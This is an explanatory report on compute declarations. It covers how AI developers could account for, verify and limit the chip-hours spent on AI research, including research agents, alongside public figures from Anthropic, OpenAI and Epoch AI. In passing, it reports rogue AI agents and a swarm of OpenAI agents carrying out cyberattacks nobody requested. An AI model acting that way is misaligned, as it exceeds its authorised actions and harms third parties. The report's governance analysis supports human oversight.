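# Accounting for the computing power that AI developers spend on internal AI research

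## What a compute declaration is and why one is proposed

A compute declaration is a periodic statement in which an AI developer, or the state that hosts it, reports how many AI chips it has and how many hours those chips spent on each use. Researchers and policy groups proposed several versions in 2026. Most of these proponents want to slow AI companies' use of AI to build better AI, and nobody can enforce a limit on that without knowing how the companies use their chips. The declaration is modeled on a financial account, with a total, a list of uses that should add up to it, and an auditor who checks both.

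### Chips, training and inference

An AI chip such as Nvidia's H100, or the newer and faster B200, performs a very large number of multiplications and additions in parallel. An AI model is essentially a long list of numbers called weights. Using or improving the model means repeatedly multiplying these weights by other numbers.

During training, the chips pass text or other data through the model, compare the output with the desired output, and adjust the model's weights slightly to reduce the error. Training a large model takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips. Inference means running a trained model to produce output. When a user types a question, the chips compute the answer piece by piece without changing the weights. Training takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per word of text as inference, because the chips also have to calculate the adjustments. An experiment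 is usually one or more small training runs that researchers use to find out whether a new method or dataset is worth trying at full scale.

The same chip can do all of this and can switch tasks within minutes. The basic unit of a declaration is the chip-hour, which is one AI chip allocated for one hour, whether or not it is fully busy. A count of chip-hours doesn't show what the chips were used for, so somebody has to record that.

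AI companies now hand a growing part of their research to agents. A research agent is a model that runs in a loop with access to the company's code and machines. It reads earlier results, writes code, starts an experiment on the company's chips, analyses the outcome and picks the next thing to try. The agent's own reading and writing is inference, but the experiments it starts are separate jobs that can use far more computing power. In a hypothetical example, an agent that uses 2 chip-hours of inference in an afternoon and starts a ten-hour test run on 64 chips has caused 642 chip-hours of computing.

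Proposals differ in which of these hours they count. *Internal research inference* is inference that a developer runs for its own AI research, chiefly through such agents. In the example, it comes to 2 chip-hours. *Research compute* is all computing used to improve AI capabilities, including experiments, training, data generation and internal research inference. In the example, it comes to all 642 chip-hours. Many proposals limit research compute, although the public argument for them is mostly about agents. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal from the forecasting and policy group AI Futures Project, would have companies log both and link the record of each experiment to the agent that started it.

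Some work is still hard to classify. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, so the practice attempts are a form of inference done for the purpose of training. Dean and Larsen list them under internal inference. Under either label, they count as research compute as long as the aim is a more capable model.

### The sum behind every declaration

All the proposals depend on one identity:

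**available chip-hours = customer serving + research compute + safety work + idle time + unexplained balance**

Customer serving is inference for outside users. Safety work covers the classifiers that screen customer traffic for misuse, and research that has little or no effect on capabilities. Idle time includes spare chips, breakdowns and new racks not yet in use. The unexplained balance is the hours available minus all declared uses and declared idle time.

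The worked numbers are for an invented company, the example developer, which has 200,000 H100 and 350,000 B200 chips. US export-control rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. By that measure, a B200 equals about 2.3 H100s, so the whole fleet equals about 1 million H100-equivalents. Dean and Larsen imagine a declaration every two weeks, or 336 hours. The table uses the shares from their illustration of a company under no limit.

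| Illustrative arithmetic for the example developer | Share | Million H100-equivalent hours in two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Customer serving | 19% | 63.8 |
| Research compute | 66% | 221.8 |
| Safety work | 8% | 26.9 |
| Idle time | 7% | 23.5 |
| Unexplained balance | 0% | 0.0 |

The five lines add up to 336 million hours. The 66% covers all research compute, with 64% for capability research and 2% for customer traffic on which the company later trains its models. Internal research inference is part of the 64%, but Dean and Larsen give no separate figure for it in their illustration.

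The balance is zero because the developer supplied both the total and the declared uses. It becomes informative once someone else supplies the total. Suppose an auditor works through purchase records and finds 1.05 million H100-equivalents. The available hours rise to 352.8 million, the declared uses still add up to 336 million, and 16.8 million hours, or 4.8%, are unexplained. That is equivalent to 50,000 H100s running continuously for the two weeks. The developer may have forgotten to record a delivery, or it may have deliberately left out a research cluster. A balance of zero doesn't prove honesty either, because a developer can record research as customer serving without changing the sum.

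### From single training runs to "pacing"

Compute accounting originally meant adding up the computation behind one model. Training compute is a rough proxy for what a model can do, so legislators can use it to trigger closer scrutiny, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes. Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting (2025)* covers the accounting that such laws require.

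Treaty researchers have studied the related problem of how one country could check another's training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines ways to locate chips and to establish that known chips are not doing large-scale training. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that states could verify many such agreements without speculative advances in technology, though some would need heavy investment in new equipment. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would limit the size of training runs and check the limit by tracking chips and their use. It would handle dangerous research mainly through legal prohibitions. A developer whose agents run thousands of small experiments could improve its methods every week and still pass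 a check for large training runs.

By the summer of 2026 the companies were worried about this kind of progress. Quartz reported that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued in June that a credible slowdown would require several leading laboratories to stop together and verify one another, and that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies wrote that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that each is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for a joint slowdown do not exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The letter's site gives 1,171 signatories; Willison (2026) noted 1,324 on 2 August. According to Fortune (2026), a wave of incidents with rogue AI agents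 prompted the letter, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed, and in September he gave his own reasons in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. To address verification, he proposed that outside evaluators with employee-like access work inside each company. Companies in democracies would then coordinate on limits, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questioned whether the industry should police itself and pointed out that the company making the proposal was winning the race. The same objection could be raised against a compute declaration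 checked only by the company that wrote it. The United Nations (2025) had already concluded, in a brief on verifying frontier AI, that self-reporting cannot replace external oversight.

The AI Futures Project came to compute accounting through its work on international agreements. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* describes an international effort to pace AI development. A week after the open letter, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, considered what the United States could do by itself. Their options include a temporary pause, minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, a limit on which models may do AI research, and a ceiling on risk. In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that another organisation, Americans for Responsible Innovation, had proposed a framework under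 which firms would disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

### Lifland's argument

In November, Lifland (2026) argued in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a published declaration of compute use, checked by an outside auditor (VCAD for short), should come before any other measure. He claims that almost every limit on AI development short of "shutting off the GPUs" needs such accounts, including limits that never mention compute. He puts his confidence at medium.

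Even a rule that requires only a safeguard, such as a monitor that watches every research agent, needs a restriction on inputs as a backup. If a company fails to install the monitor, the regulator must be able to stop something, for instance all training runs above a certain size. The company could break that restriction by misreporting what it did on chips the auditor knows about, or by doing the forbidden work on chips the auditor doesn't know about. The auditor therefore needs records of what the known chips did, to catch false reports, and a complete count of chips, to rule out hidden ones. Together, the records and the count make up a verified compute account.

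One of Lifland's examples is a deployment lag, a rule that a company must wait before it uses a new model internally. To check compliance, an auditor would have to distinguish internal jobs from customers' jobs and confirm that no internal job runs the restricted model. A model already on sale could also do research on the customer side, and the results could then return to the company, or the company could rent a competitor's model to do the research. These checks would be of little use if the list of clusters were incomplete.

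Eight days later, Larsen and Dean (2026) made the claim more cautiously in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, calling accounts "evidently needed" for limits on compute and "highly desirable" for other limits. The softer wording fits the argument better. Lifland shows that developers could use unmonitored chips to get around nearly any rule, but how serious that is depends on how many chips a violation takes and what else might reveal it, such as an employee disclosing it.

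### Which limits could do without accounts

A full shutdown is the clearest case in which inspectors would not have to sort computing hours by purpose, as Lifland grants. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, expects that states which agreed to stop training now would probably have to switch off their data centers and use inspectors and satellites to confirm it, because the tools for checking what running chips do are not ready. Inspectors would still need to find every data center. If the machines stayed on, the hours would have to be sorted. For example, Lifland and colleagues suggest that a government could impose a pause by requiring companies to devote all their compute to customers, and somebody would then have to check that the chips were really serving customers.

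A cap on the number of chips a company or country may own also works without sorting computing power by use. It limits only the total, so counting the chips is enough.

Other limits can be checked without even a count. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, lists the voluntary steps that Anthropic announced at the end of November, including a pause in the general release of new frontier models and the transfer of more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Customers can see whether a new model is on sale, and an evaluator can check the transfers against staff lists. But a release pause does not stop the company from building and using stronger models in-house, so it is not pacing in Lifland's sense of delaying when a given capability exists. Moving researchers removes an input to development, but the effect shrinks as agents take over the work those people did. An evaluator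 would then want to know how many hours the agents work.

Anthropic also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. A rule requiring such a delay needs only limited accounting. The auditor has to know where the large clusters are and whether one of them is running a single huge job, which is close to the check that Scher and Thiergart studied. Lifland grants this for the sake of argument but replies that delaying training alone leaves researchers free to keep improving their methods. Those improvements may cause a sudden jump when training resumes, or leak to competitors in the meantime. Slowing that research requires a limit on the compute used for it, and therefore full accounts.

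The most demanding test is a rule now in force at Anthropic. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research that aims to make future models more capable (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). In his follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called for legal speed limits on AI that improves itself. For legislation, he suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. Häggström finds the 14 days absurdly short, and Lifland and colleagues had suggested perhaps nine months, but the length makes little difference to the auditor's task.

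The wording does not mention compute. But safety and security staff may use the new model during the wait, so an evaluator needs a log of internal inference by model and purpose to distinguish permitted uses from forbidden ones. The percentages in a published declaration would hardly help, because rounding would hide one per cent of the example developer's fleet, which is 10,000 H100-equivalents and enough to run a great many research agents. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* raises the same objection to coarse totals in general, arguing that the split between training and inference reveals little about compliance with finer rules and that a verifier needs evidence on individual jobs. Dean and Larsen's design for VCAD does collect a record for each job, so the objection applies more to the published summary than to the log behind it.

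Amodei's embedded evaluators could read such logs, and for a waiting period they may be better placed than an accountant. But they can read logs only for the clusters they know about. To find out whether there are other clusters, somebody has to count all the chips.

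## How AI developers divide their compute today

No AI developer has published a full compute declaration, so anyone setting a budget has to start from partial figures. Anthropic has measured one week of its research compute and has broken down half a year's computing bill in a securities filing. OpenAI has put a price on the AI that its researchers use. The research group Epoch AI estimates from outside how much computing power five developers have. The figures use different units and cover different periods, and most concern research compute as a whole, not internal research inference.

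### Anthropic's measurement of one week in July

Anthropic published its measurement in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* on 17 September 2026, days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. The company proposed to track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its compute. It included compute partly because it considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

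Anthropic estimated that safety research took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research in the week of 13 to 20 July. It also gave a figure of 12% for "AI-driven" research, which news reports interpret differently. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, and Park's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a summary for Korean developers, safety work took 12% of the compute behind AI-driven research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) says that AI-driven research took 12% of all research compute. EconoTimes probably misread the figure, since the other two reports agree with each other and appeared within a day of Anthropic's publication.

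If the two percentages are right, they put an upper limit on the share of research compute, *a*, that went to AI-driven research. The safety part of AI-driven research took 0.12 × *a* of research compute, which can't exceed the 6% that all safety research took. So *a* is at most 0.06 / 0.12, or about half, though it could be much less.

The meaning of "AI-driven" is also unclear. Neither IT之家 nor EconoTimes reports a definition or says whether the term includes experiments that agents launch. For the agent in the earlier example, 642 chip-hours would count if those experiments are included, and 2 if they are not. Anyone basing a limit on this measurement would need the definition first.

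In the same publication, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research work in August, up from less than 1% in February. This figure is better known than the ones above and easy to confuse with them, but it measures a share of work, and a task that Claude leads may use very little compute or a great deal. According to IT之家, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from July work records, Slack messages and other documents and grouped them under 542 headings. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation on a scale devised by Epoch AI.

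Anthropic regards its safety percentages as conservative because they exclude work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the compute for safety classifiers. It also pointed out that safety research often needs less compute than training a frontier model, so a small share of compute doesn't necessarily mean a small effort.

Dean and Larsen divide research the same way, counting anything with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities work. In their illustration, which supplies the example developer's shares, 64% of all compute goes to capabilities research and 4% to other research. Other research is 5.9% of the two combined, almost exactly Anthropic's figure. The example developer's 8% for safety work is higher because it includes another 4% for classifiers, which Anthropic left out.

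The measurement covered only one week, so a large training run that started or finished in July could have changed the shares considerably. Anthropic also sorted the work into categories itself. Park says an outside check would require Anthropic to publish its category definitions with the numbers, and someone to rerun its classifier on a random sample of the work. The company plans to let embedded outside evaluators monitor these measures.

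### A computing bill in dollars

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies submit to US regulators before selling shares to the public. The filing shows $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expense for the six months to 30 June, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of this went to research and development and an estimated share of less than a third to serving customers. The research figure does not separate out the compute used to run AI research agents.

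Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their compute declarations through a channel with penalties for misreporting, such as financial disclosures. Securities filings have such penalties, but they show what a company paid, and the same payment can buy very different amounts of computing.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert spending on computing into a number of chips. Epoch estimates that at the end of 2024, Anthropic was spending on cloud computing at a rate of $3.58 billion a year and paying about $1.95 per H100-equivalent hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so this would rent about 209,000 H100-equivalents around the clock. Epoch puts the hourly price between $1.50 and $2.50. At those prices, the $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026 would rent an average of 0.8 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents. The uncertainty is larger than this range suggests, because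 prices have changed since 2024 and "infrastructure" may include things other than chips.

The *split* can also change when dollars replace chip-hours. Suppose the example developer pays $2 an hour for an H100 and $3 for a B200 (both prices are invented). The B200 does 2.3 times the work for 1.5 times the money. Research takes 66% of the H100-equivalent hours in either of the following cases:

| Illustrative arithmetic for the example developer | Research share of H100-equivalent hours | Research share of the bill |
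|---|---|---|
| Research runs only on B200s | 66% | about 60% |
| Research takes all the H100s first, then B200s | 66% | about 69% |

A company could lower the research share of its computing bill by moving researchers to newer chips, without doing less research. The bill also covers hours when rented chips sit idle, and accountants have to assign that cost to a particular use or spread it across all uses.

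Comparing companies is even harder. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion, yet its data center capacity at the end of the year was reportedly about 75% of OpenAI's. Epoch suggests several explanations. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity too late in the year to affect its annual bill much, or it may pay less because it uses many of Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. The chips may also differ in how much computing they deliver per watt, or the two figures may be based on different accounting methods.

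One known difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's computing bills is that only Anthropic's includes the cost of serving customers through other companies' cloud services. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude this way, and Anthropic pays for the chips. Epoch estimates that this took roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. When Microsoft sold OpenAI's models in the same way, OpenAI did not pay for the chips.

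### Estimating a developer's compute from outside

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates the compute that each of five developers uses for research, training and inference, regardless of who owns the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs.

Epoch's best evidence is about OpenAI, the only one of the five that has disclosed its capacity in electrical power over several years. OpenAI reported 0.2 gigawatts for the end of 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and 1.9 for 2025. To convert gigawatts into chips, Epoch first has to decide what these figures cover. It assigns a 90% chance that they cover only the computing equipment and a 10% chance that they also include cooling and other facility loads. In the second case, Epoch divides by the power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a data center's total electricity use to that of its computing equipment, which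 it estimates at 1.1 to 1.7.

Next, Epoch estimates which chips use the power. OpenAI relies mostly on Nvidia chips under long contracts, so Epoch assumes that each year's additions resemble the mix of chips Nvidia had sold shortly before. By Epoch's figures, an H100 with its share of the surrounding equipment draws 1,453 watts. A GB200, from the newer B200 generation, draws 2,090 watts and does the work of 2.53 H100s. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts power 1.74 million H100-equivalents. The total would be about 1.3 million if OpenAI had only H100s and about 2.3 million if it had only GB200s.

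A second method, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending, gives a similar figure of 1.64 million for the same date. The two methods agree less closely for the end of 2024, with 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. Epoch prefers the power method because using a yearly bill requires more assumptions about how fast the company was growing within the year.

The main evidence for Anthropic's computing power is a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch notes that OpenAI may be biased and widens its range to allow for this. Epoch also has to guess how much of Anthropic's power runs Trainium2 chips, which do less computing per watt than Nvidia's newest. This guess has only a moderate effect, since raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate from 1.3 to 1.11 million H100-equivalents. As a check,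 Epoch estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana, widely reported to serve Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, and that a site in Mississippi probably added 200,000.

The parent companies of Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs own enormous numbers of chips, but they also use them for advertising and other products, and Google rents some to outside customers, including Anthropic. Epoch therefore has to estimate how much is left for each AI laboratory, and it acknowledges that the boundary between laboratory use and other uses is unclear.

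| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

These ranges are narrow enough to identify the companies that a rule should cover, but much too wide for checking a declaration. In the earlier example, the auditor found 50,000 H100-equivalents that the developer had left out, while Epoch's range for OpenAI spans more than 900,000. The estimates are also a year old, and OpenAI alone planned to roughly triple its compute spending in 2026.

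Epoch has less information on how developers divide their compute than on the totals in the table. From reported figures, it concludes that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and about half for inference for its products. In 2024, research and training took the larger share, most of which went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. The example developer, which uses 66% of its compute for research and 19% for customers, therefore resembles Anthropic more than OpenAI. A rule that imposed the same research share on every company would require a much larger change from this developer than from one that divides its compute as OpenAI did in 2025.

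Declarations from these five companies would still leave out most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five together probably used less than half.

### What $2,400 a day buys

OpenAI has come closest to putting a number on internal research inference. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, it reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day, valued at the list prices an outside customer would pay. That figure will soon be out of date. Emberson finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued the same way, has recently been doubling roughly every month (*Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*).

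List prices are useful for tracking growth and for comparing the cost of agents with salaries. Converting them to chip-hours requires knowing what share of the price pays for chips, which differs between models and changes over time. If chips cost $2 per H100-equivalent hour and make up 20% to 60% of the price, $2,400 pays for 240 to 720 hours, equivalent to 10 to 30 H100s running all day for one researcher. These cost shares are assumptions, not OpenAI's figures. If OpenAI halved its prices, the reported spending would also halve, although the agents would be using just as many chips.

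A thousand researchers at that level would use 10,000 to 30,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.6% to 1.7% of Epoch's estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025. The true total could be much higher, because the median doesn't reflect how much the heaviest users consume, and some agents may not be assigned to any one researcher.

List prices also cover only the text that agents read and write, so the $2,400 presumably excludes the experiments they start, which may well use more compute. OpenAI wrote in its September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), that its researchers often keep several agent sessions open at once and are running more experiments than before. A cap on research compute would apply to both the sessions and the experiments, but a cap on internal research inference would apply only to the sessions.

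### What developers have not published

No developer has published both its total available chip-hours for a given period and a full breakdown of them. The public doesn't know how many chip-hours any of the five companies spends on internal research inference, how many more go to experiments that agents start, or how long chips sit idle. No outside auditor has confirmed how any developer divides its compute.

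Giving outsiders access to a company does not guarantee that such figures become public. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined from inside the company how much AI was speeding up its research. METR was allowed to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Companies could object to publishing a detailed breakdown of research compute for the same reason, since it would show competitors which kinds of research they prioritise.

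## Choosing a unit that works across different chips

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures in different units, and even one company's chips are hard to add up. Suppose the example developer counted every chip-hour equally. Its research, which uses 66% of its H100-equivalent hours, would make up 53% of its raw chip-hours if it ran only on B200s, and 73% if it used all the H100s first. If research's share of raw chip-hours were capped, the company could therefore do more research by moving the work to faster chips.

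A good unit would give the same figure for the same work on any chip, and outsiders could check that figure. None of the usual units meets both criteria well. Two of them are the FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication, and the token, which is a word or part of a word that a language model processes or produces as one piece.

| Unit | What it measures | Who can check it | How a developer could game it |
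|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chip-hours | How long jobs hold chips | An auditor with the cloud provider's bills, job logs and a count of chips | Put the limited work on the fastest chips |
| Operations (FLOP) | Arithmetic | An auditor who knows the model's size and training data, or has readings from the chips | Choose the lower of two valid counts |
| TPP-hours | Peak arithmetic speed, weighted by bit length, times hours | Anyone with a list of chips and their hours | Use chips with modest arithmetic and fast memory |
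| H100-equivalent hours | Hours, scaled by a stated comparison with the H100 | The same people, once they have the ratios | Pick the comparison that flatters its chips |
| Tokens generated | Text that models write | An auditor with the logs of the inference system | Use a larger model that does more per token |
| Dollars | Payment | A financial auditor | Negotiate discounts or move costs between uses |
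| Kilowatt-hours | Electricity | The utility or the data center's owner | Use chips that do more per watt |

### From specifications to H100-equivalents

US export rules define total processing performance as

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. In each of these, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, which the rules count as two operations. Nvidia's specifications already count it as two, so in practice one multiplies the published speed by the bit length, the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies. Chips work faster with shorter numbers. Where a chip can handle several lengths, the highest product counts.

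The conversion for the example developer takes four steps:

1. An H100 peaks at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.
2. A B200 peaks at about 4,500 trillion, so its TPP is 4,500 × 8 = 36,000.
3. One B200 therefore equals 36,000 / 15,832 = 2.27 H100s.
4. The 350,000 B200s equal 796,000 H100s. With the 200,000 actual H100s, the fleet comes to 996,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1 million.

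Nvidia also advertises a higher speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips half of the multiplications. For the H100 this is 3,958 trillion, exactly double the ordinary, "dense" speed that the export rules use. A developer that used the sparse figure for its H100s and the dense one for its B200s would count a B200 as only 1.1 H100s, and an auditor would find both figures in Nvidia's documents.

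Multiplying TPP by hours gives TPP-hours, and dividing those by 15,832 gives H100-equivalent hours. The two units differ only in scale if chips are compared by TPP, but "H100-equivalent" has no single definition. Epoch AI compares chips by 8-bit speed alone. For the B200, this gives the same result as TPP, because its 4-bit speed is twice its 8-bit speed and so speed times bit length is the same for both. The newer GB300 does about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second but about 15,000 trillion 4-bit ones, which gives it a TPP of 60,000. It therefore equals 2.5 H100s by 8-bit speed and 3.8 by TPP. If a company with many GB300s reports "H100-equivalents" without stating the measure, the figure can be off by half.

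### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese buyers, to stay under US limits on arithmetic speed. It does arithmetic far more slowly than an H100 but has faster memory.

| Chip | Peak 8-bit operations per second (trillions, dense) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | H100-equivalents by TPP | H100-equivalents by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 0.15 | 1.19 |
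| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.35 | 1 | 1 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8.0 | 2.27 | 2.39 |

The H20's rating is consistent with a comparison by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP's *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025) describes the B30A as half of a B300, the chip inside the GB300, and more than 12 times as powerful as the H20. Half of the GB300's 60,000 is 30,000, which is 12.7 times the H20's 2,368.

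Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can fetch numbers from its memory. It matters for inference because a model writes one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the model's weights again for every token. A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 can fetch those weights 48 times per second and an H20 can fetch them 57 times, so for a single user the H100 can write at most 48 tokens per second and the H20 at most 57. Each token takes only two operations per weight, so the H100 uses about 0.3% of its peak arithmetic speed when it writes 48 tokens per second. The H20's slower arithmetic therefore doesn't limit how fast it can write for a single user.

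When a chip serves many requests at once, it can fetch each weight once and use it for all of them, so the arithmetic grows while the fetching stays the same. In this simplified example, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit of about 2,100 tokens per second at 37 simultaneous requests, and the H100 overtakes it at about 44. With several hundred requests, the H20's throughput falls to 0.15 times the H100's, which matches the ratio of their TPPs. Agents with long histories raise the ratio again, because the chip must also fetch each agent's history separately for every token.

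If a rule capped *internal research inference* at 10,000 H100-equivalents by TPP, a developer could comply with either 10,000 H100s or about 67,000 H20s. The H20s would together have the memory bandwidth of 80,000 H100s, so agents limited by bandwidth would generate eight times as much text on them as on the 10,000 H100s.

Measuring everything by bandwidth would cause the opposite error in a cap on *research compute*. Training and reading long prompts depend mainly on arithmetic, and an H20 takes almost seven times as long as an H100 to do them, yet a bandwidth measure would count the H20 as the bigger chip. US export policy has dealt with this by limiting both arithmetic and bandwidth. When the Commerce Department eased licensing for chips bound for China in January 2026, it capped TPP at 21,000 and memory bandwidth at 6,500 gigabytes per second.

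The example developer owns no H20s. Its fleet comes to 996,000 H100-equivalents by TPP and 1,036,000 by bandwidth, a difference of 4%, which might suggest that the choice of measure matters only for unusual chips.

### Epoch's measure of inference capacity

The gap is much larger for agents on the newest mainstream chips. On 9 November, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for arithmetic speed, memory, and communication between chips. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), Epoch holds the workload fixed, models how many tokens per second each chip can deliver on it, and expresses the result in GB300-equivalents. The calculation has to account for the trade-off between the number of requests a chip handles at once and the speed each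 user gets.

By Epoch's estimate, one GB300 does about 25 times the agentic inference of an H100, though it has only 2.5 times the 8-bit speed and about 2.4 times the memory bandwidth. Part of the gap comes from how manufacturers connect the chips. A large model has to run across many chips, which exchange intermediate results for every token. The GB300 comes in groups of 72 with very fast links, while the B300, which uses the same silicon, comes in groups of eight. For that reason, Epoch puts the GB300 at about 1.9 times the B300. Any formula based only on a chip's own specifications would miss this difference.

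For a cap on internal research inference, this creates a wider gap than the H20 does. Under a cap of 10,000 H100-equivalents, measured by 8-bit speed, a developer could run its agents on 4,000 GB300s and get as much agent work as from 100,000 H100s. This wouldn't require deliberate evasion, because companies already run inference on their newest chips, where it is cheaper.

Other tests also find large ratios, though they disagree on the number. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis replays the recorded work of real coding agents to measure how many agents a system can serve at once at an acceptable speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives the first results as 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, a ratio of 41. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so the ratio would probably be higher against an H100.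 Nvidia reports that, on a different test, a GB300 system delivers up to 15 times as much per megawatt as an H200 system when both run DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times as much when they run Kimi K3.

The choice of model alone changes Nvidia's ratio by a factor of five. Memory size is a likely cause. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each, but eight H200s have only 1.1 terabytes of memory in total. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, would fit. No fixed conversion rate between a GB300 and an H200 can be right for both models, and a developer's internal models may differ from both.

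The gap also widens over time. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with Epoch's data on chip sales and found that the world's capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of 8-bit capacity could therefore do about 77% more agentic inference than a year before (4.6 / 2.6 ≈ 1.77). If a regulator capped a developer's internal research inference at a fixed number of 8-bit H100-equivalent hours, and the developer renewed its chips at the same pace as the rest of the world, its agents could still do about 77% more work after a year, even without better models.

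As a legal unit, the index would be easier to dispute than TPP. It is Epoch's model of a workload that Epoch chose, so a company that disliked its score could challenge every assumption. An auditor can calculate TPP from a published specification in a minute.

### Tokens, dollars and electricity

Counting the tokens the agents generate would avoid comparing chips. A developer's inference system already records tokens to bill customers, and Dean and Larsen's design would log them for internal use too. But a token from a model with trillions of weights takes far more computing than one from a small model, and may be far more useful to a research project. A token cap would therefore encourage a company to use its largest model and keep the answers short. Counting tokens would also work only for internal research inference, not for research compute as a whole.

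An auditor also cannot convert tokens into chip-hours at a fixed rate. Nexithon Technologies cites tests that the industry consortium MLCommons published on 23 November, in which Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system generated 48,929 tokens per second while handling 1,536 requests at once, and 804 per second while handling five. A company whose agents need fast replies will run its chips near the lower end of that range and use many more chip-hours to generate the same number of tokens.

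Software also changes the rate. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*, Nvidia raised its throughput on one model 2.7-fold in six months on the same hardware. In a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius, eight B300s generated 3.7 times as many tokens per chip-hour when they retrieved earlier context from shared storage instead of recomputing it. Auditors who used last spring's ratio to estimate chip-hours from tokens would now overstate the hours severalfold.

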